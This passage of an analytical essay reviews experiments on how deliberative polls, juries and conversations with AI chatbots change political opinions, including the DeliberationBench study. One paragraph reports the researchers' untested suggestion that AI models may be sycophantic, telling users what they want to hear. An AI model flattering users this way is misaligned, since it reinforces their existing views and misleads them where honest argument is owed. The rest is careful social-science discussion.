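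Democrats moved right on six proposals, all of which involve a new tax, program or mandate: the minimum wage, baby bonds, free college tuition for people who can't afford it, a wealth tax, a more generous Medicare for everyone and a requirement for zero-emission vehicles. Republicans moved left on all five immigration proposals, international agreements, emissions and health insurance subsidies. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that deliberation always moves people in the same political direction. More of the movement was to the left than to the right, but that balance depends on the agenda, and a weekend devoted to ambitious spending plans might have made the same people look more conservative.

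The choice of questions also affects how general the convergence appears. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that divided them less. Fishkin and his colleagues also report that people who began at 0 or 10 became less extreme on all 26 polarized proposals. Any change had to make them less extreme, since a person at 10 can only stay there or move down, but the difference from the control group was also significant on all 26.

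Party averages can also hide much of how individuals' opinions change. *Beyond Polarization* found that opinion change seems related to people selectively taking up well-reasoned arguments, and warns that standard measures of polarization may miss the complicated ways opinions reorganize.

Whether convergence brings people closer to their reflective views depends on why they disagreed. If Democrats and Republicans differ because each has heard only half the arguments, hearing the rest should narrow the gap. If they want different things, some of the gap should remain even after full consideration, and an event that closed it completely would have moved people past their reflective views. The gaps in Dallas narrowed but remained large on most of the divisive proposals, as one would expect if both explanations were partly true.

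### Climate change, 2021

In 2021 the organizers repeated the experiment online, with climate and energy as the subject. It had 962 participants, a control group of 661 and an automated moderator. According to *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, opinions changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, almost always toward doing more about climate change. On many issues, Republican support for action rose from around 35 percent to 55 percent or more. Democrats became more favorable to new nuclear plants. Most Republicans remained wary of a firm 2050 deadline for phasing out oil and gas.

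The parties also converged on climate policy, but mainly because almost everyone moved left and the skeptics had further to move. Even people who began just left of center moved further left.

The poll gives some evidence that facts caused the movement. The most conservative participants showed the largest increase in agreement with four statements about climate change being a real problem. Participants whose belief or worry increased more also tended to move further on policy, and this link was stronger than in the control group. The survey recorded all of these changes at the same time, so it can't establish which came first. Someone who comes to support wind farms may then feel that she should worry more about climate change. Still, there is strong scientific evidence that climate change is a serious problem, so a shift toward accepting it is easier to defend as learning than a shift on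 most of the statements Gastil and his colleagues studied.

Posner might have given more weight to the organizers' own views. In *Together For Our Planet* (2021), an interview published by CDDRL, a Stanford research center on democracy, Larry Diamond said his passion was to identify policies that would help the United States lead the world away from fossil fuels. The poll had the usual balanced briefing and opposing experts, and having a policy goal doesn't make a briefing unfair. But Diamond's goal is a good reason to want organizers with other goals to run the same experiment.

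### Elections in 2023 and Pennsylvania in 2025

In June 2023 more than 500 voters met online for a deliberative poll on how the United States runs its elections. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room*, a summary of the poll and its follow-up, reports that Republican support for restoring the vote to people released from prison after a felony rose from 35 to 57 percent. Republican opposition to letting party representatives challenge voters' eligibility at polling places rose from 31 to 63 percent. Democrats became more supportive of random ballot audits, which Republicans had favored more at the start.

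Democrats and Republicans did not converge on every issue. In Stanford CDDRL's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues*, Diamond said he was not surprised that they remained far apart on the Electoral College, where their interests obviously diverge. The gap widened on whether ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference, would better reflect the public's views. Agreement rose from 57 to 71 percent among Democrats but only from 33 to 36 percent among Republicans.

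There were more exceptions in Pennsylvania, where 175 voters spent a weekend in June 2025 discussing 65 proposals. In Stanford CDDRL's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides, Reduce Polarization*, Fishkin said that participants "consistently depolarized" on issues that cable news treats as hopeless partisan battles. That is true of some proposals, such as giving Taiwan military support against a Chinese invasion, where support rose from 30 to 69 percent among Democrats and from 42 to 72 percent among Republicans.

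But the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's summary of results, *America in One Room* (2025), also includes cases in which the parties moved apart. Support for grants to help rural hospitals hire staff rose from 89 to 97 percent among Democrats and fell from 83 to 72 percent among Republicans, widening the gap from 6 points to 25. Support for more visas for low-skilled workers rose in both parties, but by 28 points among Democrats and 20 among Republicans. With so few participants, each party's percentages probably come from fewer than a hundred people, so some of these differences may be due to chance, and so may some of the cases in which the parties came together.

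### Forecasting the direction

The organizers don't claim they can forecast results. "We can never predict what participants' opinions will be after deliberation," Alice Siu, one of the lab's directors, told Stanford CDDRL after the 2023 poll. Fishkin called the Republican shift on voting rights for felons "large and surprising", and Diamond was surprised by how far Republicans moved on climate in 2021. The paper on the Dallas poll did hypothesize that divided parties would converge, but its authors say some of the results surprised them too, so the hypothesis probably shouldn't count as a successful forecast.

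By the time of the 2021 analysis, researchers expected convergence because of an earlier experiment, and they found it again on a new subject and in a new format. This expectation is useful but crude. It predicts that a large gap between parties will shrink, but not which party will move or whether a proposal will gain or lose support overall.

Past polls on similar proposals may be a better guide. Several of the proposals in Pennsylvania resembled ones from 2019 or 2023, although the wording sometimes differed. A prediction that opinion would move the same way again would have been fairly accurate.

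| Proposal | Earlier change | Pennsylvania, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| More visas for low-skilled workers | Up in both parties, 2019 | 25% to 50% |
| Protection for people brought to the country illegally as children | Up in both parties, 2019 | 45% to 56% |
| Fewer refugees | Down in both parties, 2019 | About 43% before and after |
| Baby bonds | Down in both parties, 2019 | 45% to 34% |
| Free college tuition | Down among Democrats, flat among Republicans, 2019 | 60% to 46% |
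| Making sure everyone who wants to vote can do so | 75% to 92%, 2023 | 83% to 96% |
| Ranked-choice voting | 44% to 53% for congressional primaries, 2023 | Up to 37% for local elections |

Opinion moved in the same direction on six of the seven proposals and did not change on the seventh. This comparison was made after the fact and covers very few proposals. The same laboratory was also involved in all three polls, so any lasting slant in its materials would make the results repeat. But EuroPolis participants, a different group on another continent, also moved toward favoring immigration and climate action, so the pattern on those two subjects is less likely to be peculiar to one American series.

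Forecasting from the general subject is riskier than forecasting from a similar proposal. Pennsylvanians' support for low-skilled visas doubled, but their support for automatic green cards for foreign graduates of American universities fell from 41 to 30 percent, and Democrats accounted for much of the drop. On green cards, participants weighed keeping skilled workers in the country against more competition for jobs and the loss of talent to other countries. The worry about jobs could also apply to low-skilled visas, but support for those rose, apparently because people were thinking about labor shortages on farms and building sites. A forecaster would have had to guess which argument would persuade participants in each case.

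Changes in opinion would be even harder to predict on a subject without any history. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll on regulating AI that the lab held in October 2025, with 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado. The poll centered on a Colorado law about algorithms that make predictions and decisions. Forecasters would have had few comparable proposals to go by, and many participants probably had no settled opinion beforehand.

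## Is it the information or the discussion that changes opinions?

When there are no earlier polls on a subject, a forecaster could still try to predict the result from what causes opinions to change. Participants in a deliberative poll read a briefing, question experts and argue with strangers, and any of these might change their minds. If they change their minds mainly by learning, a researcher who wants to simulate a deliberation only has to model how someone with given values responds to new facts and arguments, and can treat each person separately. If meeting other people matters more, the simulation also has to model the conversation accurately, including who speaks up, who answers, and how a participant reacts when she finds out that the stranger beside her lives on the minimum wage. Leike's plan had copies of a language model debate one another, which would be unnecessary if people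 changed their minds mainly by learning.

The answer also matters for the idea of a reflective opinion. The definition of the full-consideration attitude doesn't mention other people, but Yudkowsky objected to extrapolating each person alone.

Learning and discussion are hard to separate, because people learn by talking and can also argue in their own heads. The political theorist Robert Goodin calls the latter "deliberation within". *Talking It Out With Others vs. Deliberation Within* (Landemore and Mercier, 2012) describes it as imagining oneself in other people's places and working out what they would say. It appeals to Goodin partly because, unlike a group discussion, it is something a whole country can do.

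### Preparing at home and deliberating on site

Most deliberative polls survey people before and after the whole event, so they can't show which part of it changed opinions. To find out, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues built a randomized experiment into a poll in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*. In March 2002, 132 residents of the area around New Haven, Connecticut, spent a weekend considering whether the regional airport should expand its passenger service and whether towns should share the property taxes they collect from new businesses.

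Everyone received a briefing on both issues beforehand. The researchers then randomly chose eight of the 16 small groups to spend Saturday morning on the airport and the afternoon on taxes, while the other eight did the reverse. Participants answered the same questions by telephone when they were recruited, then in writing after the first session and again on Sunday. By the middle survey, everyone had had the same invitation, briefing and weeks to prepare, but each half had deliberated on only one issue. A difference between the halves should therefore come from the session itself.

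The scales in the table run from −1 to 1. Higher numbers mean a stronger preference for sharing taxes (by voluntary agreement or with state incentives) over local control, or for expanding passenger service over ending it.

| Attitude | Groups | Before | After first session | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing taxes | Taxes first | −0.153 | 0.160 | 0.250 |
| Sharing taxes | Airport first | −0.074 | −0.086 | 0.232 |
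| Expanding the airport | Airport first | 0.500 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Expanding the airport | Taxes first | 0.577 | 0.493 | 0.526 |

The session made a large difference on taxes. People who had deliberated on the issue moved 0.313 toward sharing, while those who had only prepared for it moved 0.012 the other way. When this second group later deliberated on taxes, they moved 0.318 toward sharing. On the airport, support for expansion fell by 0.168 among people who had discussed it and by 0.085 among people who hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither group changed much after that. Much of the small shift on the airport therefore seems to have happened before the weekend, although some of it may come from the switch from a telephone interview to a written questionnaire.

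Farrar and colleagues think the issues differed because people had already heard so much about the airport. In the previous year, the main local newspaper had run 74 articles on airport expansion and mentioned tax sharing seven times. At the first interview, participants answered 39 percent of the airport questions correctly but only 25 percent of those on tax sharing. Depending on how good the public debate had been, most people might already have been close to their fully informed positions or stuck far from them, and a weekend would have little effect in either case. The explanation is plausible, but any two issues differ in many ways, so comparing only these two can't show that publicity was the reason.

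Everyone had been sent the briefing, but people who had not yet deliberated on taxes had evidently not absorbed much of it. They had improved by only 6 percentage points on two factual questions about tax sharing, compared with 40 points among those who had deliberated. So the experiment shows that mailing people a briefing had little effect on this issue, but it doesn't show that discussion matters more than reading, because the information might have had more effect if they had absorbed it.

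The on-site session also combined small-group discussion with questions to a panel of experts, so the experiment can't separate the influence of other citizens from that of the experts. Because the researchers randomized 16 groups, and the members of each group heard the same conversation, the sample gives less independent evidence than 132 separate people would.

EuroPolis, the 2009 deliberative poll on immigration and climate change, also provides evidence about the preparation period. Smets and Isernia's *The Role of Deliberation in Attitude Change* reports participants' average answers at four points in time.

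| Measure | First interview | On arrival | End of event | Weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration is a cultural threat (0–10) | 5.52 | 5.32 | 5.17 | 5.25 |
| The EU benefits my country (1–5) | 3.87 | 4.05 | 4.14 | 4.15 |
| Put the economy before the climate (0–10) | 4.15 | 3.76 | 3.37 | 3.68 |
| Factual questions answered correctly, out of 6 | 1.18 | 1.66 | 2.19 | 2.12 |

Participants had changed on all three attitudes by the end of the event, and between half and two-thirds of each change happened before they arrived. They had also done about half of their measured learning before arriving. Reading may not account for all of this early change, because participants probably also talked about the issues at home, and a European election campaign was under way. The campaign may explain some of the early change on climate, because the control group moved in the same direction. The control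 group barely moved on the other two attitudes, so preparation is a more likely cause there.

### Hearing witnesses and talking to other jurors

Citizens' juries, which are smaller than deliberative polls and aim for a joint recommendation, usually hear evidence first and discuss it afterward, so researchers can survey the jurors in between. Goodin and Niemeyer, in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, did this with twelve jurors who met in January 2000 to consider the Bloomfield Track, a controversial road through the rainforest of northern Queensland, Australia. The jurors visited the road, received briefings and questioned witnesses, then discussed the options among themselves.

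The jurors' attitudes changed far more during the information stage than during the discussion stage. Jurors who had feared for the nearby coral reefs became less worried, and so did those who had thought that tourism and remote towns depended on the road. During the discussion stage, only one attitude changed by a similar amount, the belief that any decision about the road would leave the juror personally worse off. Three-quarters of the jurors ranked discussion as the least important reason they changed their minds. Goodin and Niemeyer attributed the change to seeing the site, concentrating on the issue and listening to experts, and "virtually none of it" to talking as a jury.

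Landemore and Mercier dispute this reading. They have a stake in the question because their theory is that human reasoning evolved for arguing with other people and works worse in solitude, but their objections are good. The jurors talked over tea and lunch during the information stage and decided together what to ask the witnesses. They also knew they would have to defend their views later, which may have made them think harder. The questionnaire called the first stage "information", which could have influenced how jurors explained their changes of opinion. Goodin and Niemeyer point out that people in the area had been arguing informally about the road for years, so a bit more informal talk probably didn't change the jurors' minds. Landemore and Mercier reply that people may listen more carefully on a jury, where their opinion matters.

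The order of the stages is also a problem. If the witnesses and the jurors would raise the same arguments, whichever stage came first would change people's minds and the other would appear useless. To rule this out, some juries would have to talk before they heard any evidence. With twelve jurors and no control group, the results also depend heavily on a few individuals.

Replication has addressed the small number of jurors, but information still came before deliberation. Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, surveyed three Scottish juries on wind farms, one in a place that had a wind farm, one where developers had planned one, and one with neither. The jurors answered questions at the start and again after stages of information, reflection and deliberation. In all three juries, the information stage influenced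 opinions the most, but the size and direction of the changes depended on who was on the jury.

Hughes and Pollard (2014), in *Changing hats*, a review for a British public-dialogue program, cite the Australian jury and the New Haven poll as evidence for opposite views of what changes people's minds. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Participants questioned experts in person during the "information" stage in Australia and during the "deliberation" session in New Haven. In both places, opinions moved most during the stage that included this questioning. Perhaps hearing and questioning experts matters more than either reading at home or talking to fellow citizens. This would explain both results, though neither study tested it directly.

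### Knowledge, arguments and prior outlook

If learning or argument changes opinions, we might expect participants who learned most or heard the widest range of arguments to end up with different views from the rest. Smets and Isernia tested this at EuroPolis by comparing how well education, factual knowledge, general outlook and the sense of having heard opposing arguments predicted participants' attitudes. General outlook, such as hostility to immigrants or a feeling of being European, was by far the best predictor. Knowledge mattered little, and the sense of having heard opposing arguments never had a significant effect.

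This evidence against learning and argument is weaker than it appears. Hostility to immigrants is so close to seeing them as a cultural threat that one would predict the other whatever happened at the event. A six-question quiz is a crude measure of knowledge, especially when participants averaged only about two correct answers at the end. The measure of argument combined participants' ratings of whether the moderator tried to get opposing arguments considered and whether they had learned about people unlike themselves. Participants who liked the event would probably rate both highly, whatever arguments they heard. The analysis also mostly explains why participants differed from one another, which may have little to do with why they changed.

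Smets and Isernia also conclude that deliberation tied people's views on immigration more closely to their general outlook. But by their own figures, this tie was already stronger among participants than among controls at the first interview, and it grew only slightly afterward, by an amount that could be chance. It is safer to conclude that a simulation needs an accurate picture of what people thought beforehand, because without one even a perfect model of learning would start from the wrong opinions.

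### Deliberating alone

A more direct approach is to give people the same material and randomly assign some to discuss it and others to think it over alone. In *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues did this for immigration reform in 2017, with 402 constituents of two American senators.

In one condition, 198 people joined moderated text chats in groups of two to nine. They watched short videos, weighed the drawbacks of several policies and discussed them. Another 102 people went through the same steps alone, in a questionnaire designed to stop them from rushing ahead. The remaining 102, the control group, had the same material but could skip it.

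| Outcome, compared with the control group | Group discussion | Thinking alone |
|---|---|---|
| All 41 questions combined | +5.8 points | +3.3 points |
| Satisfaction with the session | +10 | +4 |
| Feeling that one's mind had changed | +9 | +5 |
| Factual knowledge | +4 | +7 |

The difference in knowledge could be due to chance, but nothing suggests that people needed a discussion to learn the facts. Discussion did make them more likely to feel that their minds had changed. The questions used to measure this covered clarity, respect for opponents and new reasons as well as new positions, so someone could score high without switching sides. Minozzi and colleagues did not report how far opinions on immigration policy moved. People who enjoyed the conversation might also overestimate its effect on them.

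The group sessions also lasted longer, at 45 minutes to an hour, while the solitary questionnaire took only 10 to 20 minutes. Spending an extra half hour on the subject might have had some of the same effects without any discussion. Finally, group members had to attend at a set time, which probably screened out some less interested people. The researchers weighted the data to balance the groups on characteristics such as party, education and interest in politics, but weighting can't correct for differences that they didn't measure.

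### Discussing policy with an AI model

Talking with a chatbot is somewhere between reading and meeting other people. The user can ask questions and get replies, but the chatbot has no vote, no job to protect and no bad experience to describe. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, March 2026) compared the effects of such conversations with those of deliberative polls.

The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant rated a set of proposals, usually from 0 to 10, then exchanged text messages with one of six AI models and rated the proposals again. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers didn't instruct the models to persuade anyone, and they encouraged participants to treat the models as discussion partners. A randomly chosen quarter of the participants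 formed a control group and talked about travel instead. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

All 65 proposals came from earlier deliberative polls. Twenty-nine, on American taxes, benefits, elections and energy, came from America in One Room events. The other 36, on how chatbots should behave, came from a 2023 forum on generative AI held with Meta. Hewitt and colleagues compared how far average support for each proposal moved after the AI conversations with how far it had moved in the original poll.

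The two sets of shifts were correlated, both for American politics (p = 0.02) and for chatbots (p = 0.01). If the proposals were independent, these p-values would correspond to correlations of a little over 0.4, which would leave more than four-fifths of the variation unexplained. Sampling error in both the polls and the experiment would make the observed correlations weaker than the true ones. However, many proposals were similar, such as three on ranked-choice voting, so there were fewer than 65 independent tests.

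The control group, who talked about travel, showed no significant link (p = 0.46 and 0.26), so chatting with an AI or thinking about the questions a second time probably doesn't explain the result. But the control group was a third as large as the group that discussed policy, so a weak link would have been harder to detect.

This is the best evidence so far that people can change their views in roughly the same direction as people in a deliberative poll without meeting any other citizens. It fits the jury results, in which information seemed to cause most of the change in opinion. But it doesn't show that reading would be enough, because this study's participants could ask questions and raise objections. A group that only read the same facts and arguments would have helped settle that.

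Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how the six models affected opinions, even though participants rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most measures of the experience. This suggests that the content of the conversations mattered more than how much people liked them. The models may have had similar effects because they offer similar facts and arguments, but the researchers caution that similar changes of opinion can have different causes.

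### Meeting the other side

In the original polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on the ten-point scale. After the AI conversations, it grew by 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

A deliberative poll and conversations with an AI can shift average opinion by the same amount but affect the partisan gap differently. Suppose Democrats rate a proposal at 7 and Republicans rate it at 3, and the parties are equal in size. In the poll, Democrats stay at 7 and Republicans rise to 4. After the AI conversations, both parties rise by half a point, to 7.5 and 3.5. The overall average rises from 5 to 5.5 in both cases, but the gap shrinks to 3 in the poll and stays at 4 after the AI conversations. A method that predicts the average correctly could therefore still be wrong about who changed their minds.

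Contact with opponents is an obvious explanation. Deliberative polls seat Democrats and Republicans at the same table for a weekend, while nobody in the AI experiment met a person from the other party. This might matter because, according to Landemore and Mercier, people are much better at finding arguments for what they already believe than arguments against it, but can judge an opposing argument quite well when somebody else makes it. In a mixed group, each side supplies arguments the other has missed. Someone alone with a chatbot largely steers the conversation with her own questions, so she may never ask for the best case against her view. Contact might also narrow the gap because people soften their views to fit in with the group.

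Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy instead, meaning that the models may tell users what they want to hear more than human opponents would. They did not test this. The overall spread of opinion grew by about 0.1 points after the AI conversations, as one would expect if the models encouraged people's existing views, but the growth was not significantly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07). Sycophancy also can't fully explain the result, because the link with the deliberative polls persisted within groups defined by party and by initial opinion. The two explanations overlap, since an opponent is useful partly because she doesn't simply agree.

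Other differences between the experiment and the polls could account for the result, including their length. The experiment's conversations lasted ten minutes, while the polls lasted a weekend. Individual opinions in the experiment moved by an average of 0.94 points on the American political questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions (0.09 and 0.13 on a 0-to-1 scale), compared with an average of 0.203 across Luskin and colleagues' 21 polls. If short conversations produce smaller effects overall, the partisan gap might have fallen by about 0.1 instead of 0.31. The reported p-value of 0.71 implies a margin of error of roughly 0.16 points either way, so the experiment can't rule out a fall of about 0.1.

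The participants also differed, since Prolific's members have signed up to answer surveys for money, while the polls began with random samples of the public. The polls took place between 2019 and 2023, before the six models came out, and partisans may have become harder to move since then. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration and some other subjects because the relevant facts had changed too much. They also had not planned the comparison of partisan gaps in advance, so its result is tentative and needs further testing.

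Information may also narrow partisan gaps, as the 2021 climate poll suggested. But its participants received a briefing, heard from experts, and talked with political opponents, so the poll can't show whether all three were needed to narrow the gaps.

A better test would use one random sample and give everyone the same amount of time. Some people would discuss an issue in a politically mixed group, some would talk to an AI model that argued firmly for the other side, and some would read the same arguments alone. If the AI narrowed the gap as much as human opponents did, people would seem to need opposing arguments more than personal contact. Simulated agents that talk to each other would have to produce those arguments and respond to them realistically, but they might not have to reproduce everything else that happens when strangers spend a weekend together.

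## Do groups change minds through reasons or through social pressure?

Strangers who spend a weekend deliberating may be swayed by social pressure as well as by arguments. They want the others at the table to like them, they hesitate to be the only one who disagrees, and they may defer to whoever sounds most confident. If their opinions change for those reasons, we have little reason to think they are moving closer to full-consideration attitudes, and a simulation that accurately reproduced the changes would only be reproducing social pressure.

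A survey can't directly show whether reasons or social pressure changed someone's mind, because a person who gave in to the group may give the same answer as one who was persuaded by a good argument. Researchers have mostly worked out what pattern of changes social pressure should produce, then checked whether deliberating groups show it.

### Sunstein's law of group polarization

The best-known prediction comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued in *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999) that deliberation tends to move a group further in the direction it already leaned. People who oppose the minimum wage, for example, are likely to oppose it more strongly after talking to one another. Group polarization in this sense is different from a widening gap between parties, because it can happen within a group made up only of Democrats if they all move left.

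One of Sunstein's two explanations is social influence. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people had to say which of three lines matched a fourth, and on their own they were wrong less than 1 percent of the time. When everyone else in the room was secretly working for Asch and gave the same wrong answer, they were wrong 36.8 percent of the time. Some people go along because they take the majority's answer as evidence, and others because they care what the majority thinks of them.

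The other explanation is that the arguments known to a like-minded group mostly favor one side. Suppose five members of a group each know a different argument for gun control and a sixth knows one against it. Each supporter arrives knowing one argument and leaves knowing five for and one against. A fair-minded listener could become more convinced without feeling any social pressure.

So group polarization can come from one-sided reasons as well as from conformity. Polarization caused by one-sided reasons is still a distortion, because the full-consideration attitude would also reflect the arguments that nobody in the room knew.

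Sunstein made an exception for deliberative polls. He noted that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarize, and attributed this to organizers supplying material on each issue instead of leaving participants to supply all the arguments. He and Fishkin therefore disagree more about how typical deliberative polls are than about what happens in them.

### The Colorado experiment

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2006), Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie tested the prediction on 63 citizens of Colorado. Some groups came from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and others from Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. All the groups discussed civil unions for same-sex couples, affirmative action and global warming. Participants met only people from their own city, and the groups had no briefing materials or moderator.

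The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives became more conservative, so the two cities ended up further apart. Opinions within the groups also became more alike. A later account, *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010), adds that even the opinions people gave anonymously became more extreme and more uniform. This suggests that people weren't just pretending to agree with the group, though it doesn't show whether pressure or one-sided argument changed their minds.

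The experiment is small, and people who heard the same conversation don't count as fully independent evidence. Its groups also lacked the political opponents, briefing and moderator of a deliberative poll. No group had just one of these features, so the experiment can't show which absence mattered.

### Measuring distortion in 21 polls

Luskin and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the 21 deliberative polls whose average opinion changes were reported earlier. The polls included 372 small groups and 139 policy issues. Each group discussed only the issues in its own poll, which gave 2,601 group-issue pairs. For each pair, they calculated three quantities, again with attitudes on a scale from 0 to 1.

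Homogenization is the fall in disagreement within the group, measured by the standard deviation (s) before and after:

H = s1 − s2

Polarization is the movement of the group's average (M) toward the nearer end of the scale:

P = (M2 − M1) × S, where S is +1 if the group started above 0.5 and −1 if it started below

Domination is the movement of the group's average toward the starting position of its socially advantaged members, meaning men, the better educated or the better off:

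D = (M2 − M1) × R, where R is +1 if the advantaged members started above the group's average and −1 if they started below

Negative values mean the opposite: growing disagreement, movement toward or past the midpoint, and movement away from the advantaged.

Suppose a group has four members. Two graduates support a proposal at 0.8 and two non-graduates support it at 0.4, so the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.2. If the non-graduates rise to 0.6 and the graduates don't move, the average rises to 0.7 and the standard deviation falls to 0.1, so H, P and D are all 0.1. If instead the graduates fall to 0.6 and the non-graduates don't move, the average falls to 0.5. H is still 0.1, but P and D are both −0.1.

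Social pressure should make all three quantities clearly positive most of the time. They weren't.

| Measure | Average | Share of pairs above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Polarization | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination by men | 0.008 | 46.4% |
| Domination by the better educated | −0.013 | 44.7% |
| Domination by the better off | 0.000 | 48.5% |
| Domination by people with all three advantages | −0.015 | 46.6% |

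These averages are tiny. In a group of 20 that leans in favor of a proposal, P would be −0.025 if five people lowered their support by 0.1 each and nobody else moved. More than half of the pairs moved away from the nearer extreme, the reverse of what Sunstein's law predicts.

Homogenization was the only one of the three that happened more often than not, and some of it may not come from deliberation. *Beyond Polarization* examined control groups in two large online polls and found that opinions grew more alike just because people answered the survey twice. On the typical question, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) fell by 6.8 percent in one control group and 5.8 percent in the other. If the groups in the 21 polls began with a standard deviation of about 0.25, a fall of 0.013 in that figure would reduce the variance by about 10 percent. Answering the survey twice could then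 explain more than half of the homogenization, though this comparison is rough because the polls differed in subject and format.

### From weak distortion to good reasons

Luskin and colleagues take these results as a sign that participants were mostly weighing the merits of the proposals. They argue that social pressure would push H, P and D above zero, while there is no particular reason to expect an honest weighing of arguments to push them either way. The argument is sensible, but the claim about honest weighing depends on an assumption about the opinions people bring with them.

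Partisan media and like-minded friends may have made some people's opinions more extreme than they would be after full consideration, while inattention may have left other people's closer to the middle. Weighing the merits should partly undo either distortion. If the two are about equally common, the corrections cancel out, and the average movement toward or away from the middle is roughly zero. Luskin and colleagues call this balance their "safest guess", since nobody can observe what people would think after full consideration.

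If the guess is wrong, P could be zero even when social pressure affects where groups end up. Suppose participants arrive too extreme, and good arguments alone would move the average group 0.05 toward the middle. If social pressure moves it 0.05 back toward the extreme, P is zero, but the average group is 0.05 more extreme than the arguments alone would have left it.

Individual groups also moved much more than the averages show. The absolute value of P is the size of the change in a group's average opinion, and it averaged 0.092. Since P itself averaged −0.022 and was above zero in 45.4 percent of pairs, the pairs that polarized must have moved about 0.08 toward the extreme on average, and the rest about 0.10 away from it. Some groups may have been right to polarize and others wrong to moderate, but we can't tell which from these figures.

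Regression to the mean probably adds to the slight moderation, because a group can count as leaning in favor just by happening to answer a little high on the first survey.

Social pressure can also push people away from extremes. The participants in Manchester started out tough on crime and became somewhat less so. They could have shifted because they learned that prison often fails or merely because they sensed that harshness sounded bad among strangers, and either would register as moderation on this measure. Deference to an expert panel could likewise move every group in the same direction without producing much homogenization, polarization or domination.

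The study establishes that groups in deliberative polls do not routinely go to extremes as the Colorado groups did, even though their opinions do change. We need other evidence to tell whether they change for good reasons.

### Do higher-status participants have more influence?

If men, graduates and richer people dominated the discussions, group averages should drift toward the views those people started with. The averages in the table show no such drift for education or income. The evidence for gender is mixed. The average movement toward the men's position was statistically significant (p = 0.03) but negligible in size (0.008), and groups moved toward the men in only 46.4 percent of pairs.

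The average could be near zero because neither side influenced the other, or because both did and their effects cancelled out, so Luskin and colleagues also tracked each side separately.

| | Movement of the disadvantaged toward the advantaged | Movement of the advantaged toward the disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.027 | 0.033 |
| Education | 0.023 | 0.057 |
| Income | 0.036 | 0.043 |

Each side moved toward the other, and the advantaged moved slightly further. Mutual persuasion could produce this pattern, but so could random variation in people's answers. Suppose the men and women in a group of 15 hold similar views, but on the first survey the men happen to answer a bit high and the women a bit low. On the second survey the two averages will tend to move closer together even if nobody has influenced anybody. But chance would move both sides by similar amounts, so it doesn't easily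 explain why the better educated moved more than twice as far as the less educated.

Another limitation of D is that it measures the direction in which a group's opinion moved but doesn't identify who moved it. If a persuasive graduate moved the group away from the view most graduates held, the result would count as evidence against domination. Gender, education and income are also only some of the sources of influence in a discussion. Confidence, fluency and local reputation could matter more, and the surveys didn't measure them.

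There is less evidence on who talks. Luskin and colleagues cite a 2009 dissertation in which Alice Siu found that advantaged and disadvantaged participants spoke for about the same length of time. Equal speaking time makes domination less likely, though people can still listen more closely to some speakers than to others.

### Random tables in nineteen cities

A stronger test would vary who people talk with and measure how their opinions change. On June 26, 2010, AmericaSpeaks brought nearly 3,000 people to town halls in 19 American cities to discuss how to reduce the federal deficit, and seated them at random. The tables usually held about ten people, so by chance some were mostly liberal, some mostly conservative and some evenly mixed. Participants had balanced reading material, and a moderator at each table made sure everyone could speak.

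In *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019) surveyed 2,793 participants at 339 tables about six proposals, such as taxing the rich and cutting defense. They used the answers to place each person on a left-right scale, then estimated how each person's movement along it depended on the others at the table. Seating was random, so any consistent relationship should come from the influence of tablemates rather than from people choosing whom to sit with.

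Participants were influenced a good deal by the other people at their table. The more conservative the rest of the table was, the more conservative a participant became, and the same was true in the liberal direction. Esterling and colleagues reasoned that if Sunstein's law held, people would respond especially strongly as their tables filled with others who shared their leanings. The lines on a graph would then curve toward the extremes. Instead, the lines were roughly straight, and if anything the effect weakened slightly. A similar AmericaSpeaks event on health care in California in 2007 gave the same result.

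This linear relationship rules out an extra push among like-minded people, but it is compatible with a milder version of Sunstein's prediction. If each additional conservative at a table moves people to the right by the same amount, people at an all-conservative table may still end up further right than they started. Few tables were that lopsided, because the organizers had recruited a varied group and mixed them across tables.

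Esterling and colleagues discount the possibility that participants simply conformed to their tables, because they filled in the last survey privately and had no reason to show it to anyone. This is less reassuring given that people in Colorado became more extreme even in their anonymous answers. Someone who spends a day going along with the others at their table may well come to agree with them, even in private.

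Other evidence from the event suggests, though not conclusively, that reasons changed people's minds. People at the same table tended to shift together on particular proposals in ways that their ideology didn't explain, and this was equally true of liberals, moderates and conservatives. Those who called the discussion informative moved more, often against their own side, with liberals shifting toward cutting programs and conservatives toward taxing the rich. But the purpose of the day was to reduce the deficit, and each of these shifts would reduce it. Participants who accepted that purpose might have both changed their answers and praised the discussion. The participants also weren't a random sample of the public, since they were willing to spend a Saturday discussing the federal budget.

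The experiment also raises a problem for the idea of a reflective opinion, because random seating affected what people thought at the end of the day even though it can't affect what they would think after full consideration. Two similar people at different tables could both have moved closer to their reflective opinions, but if one ended up clearly to the right of the other, at least one of them hadn't reached theirs.

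### What people said and how opinions moved

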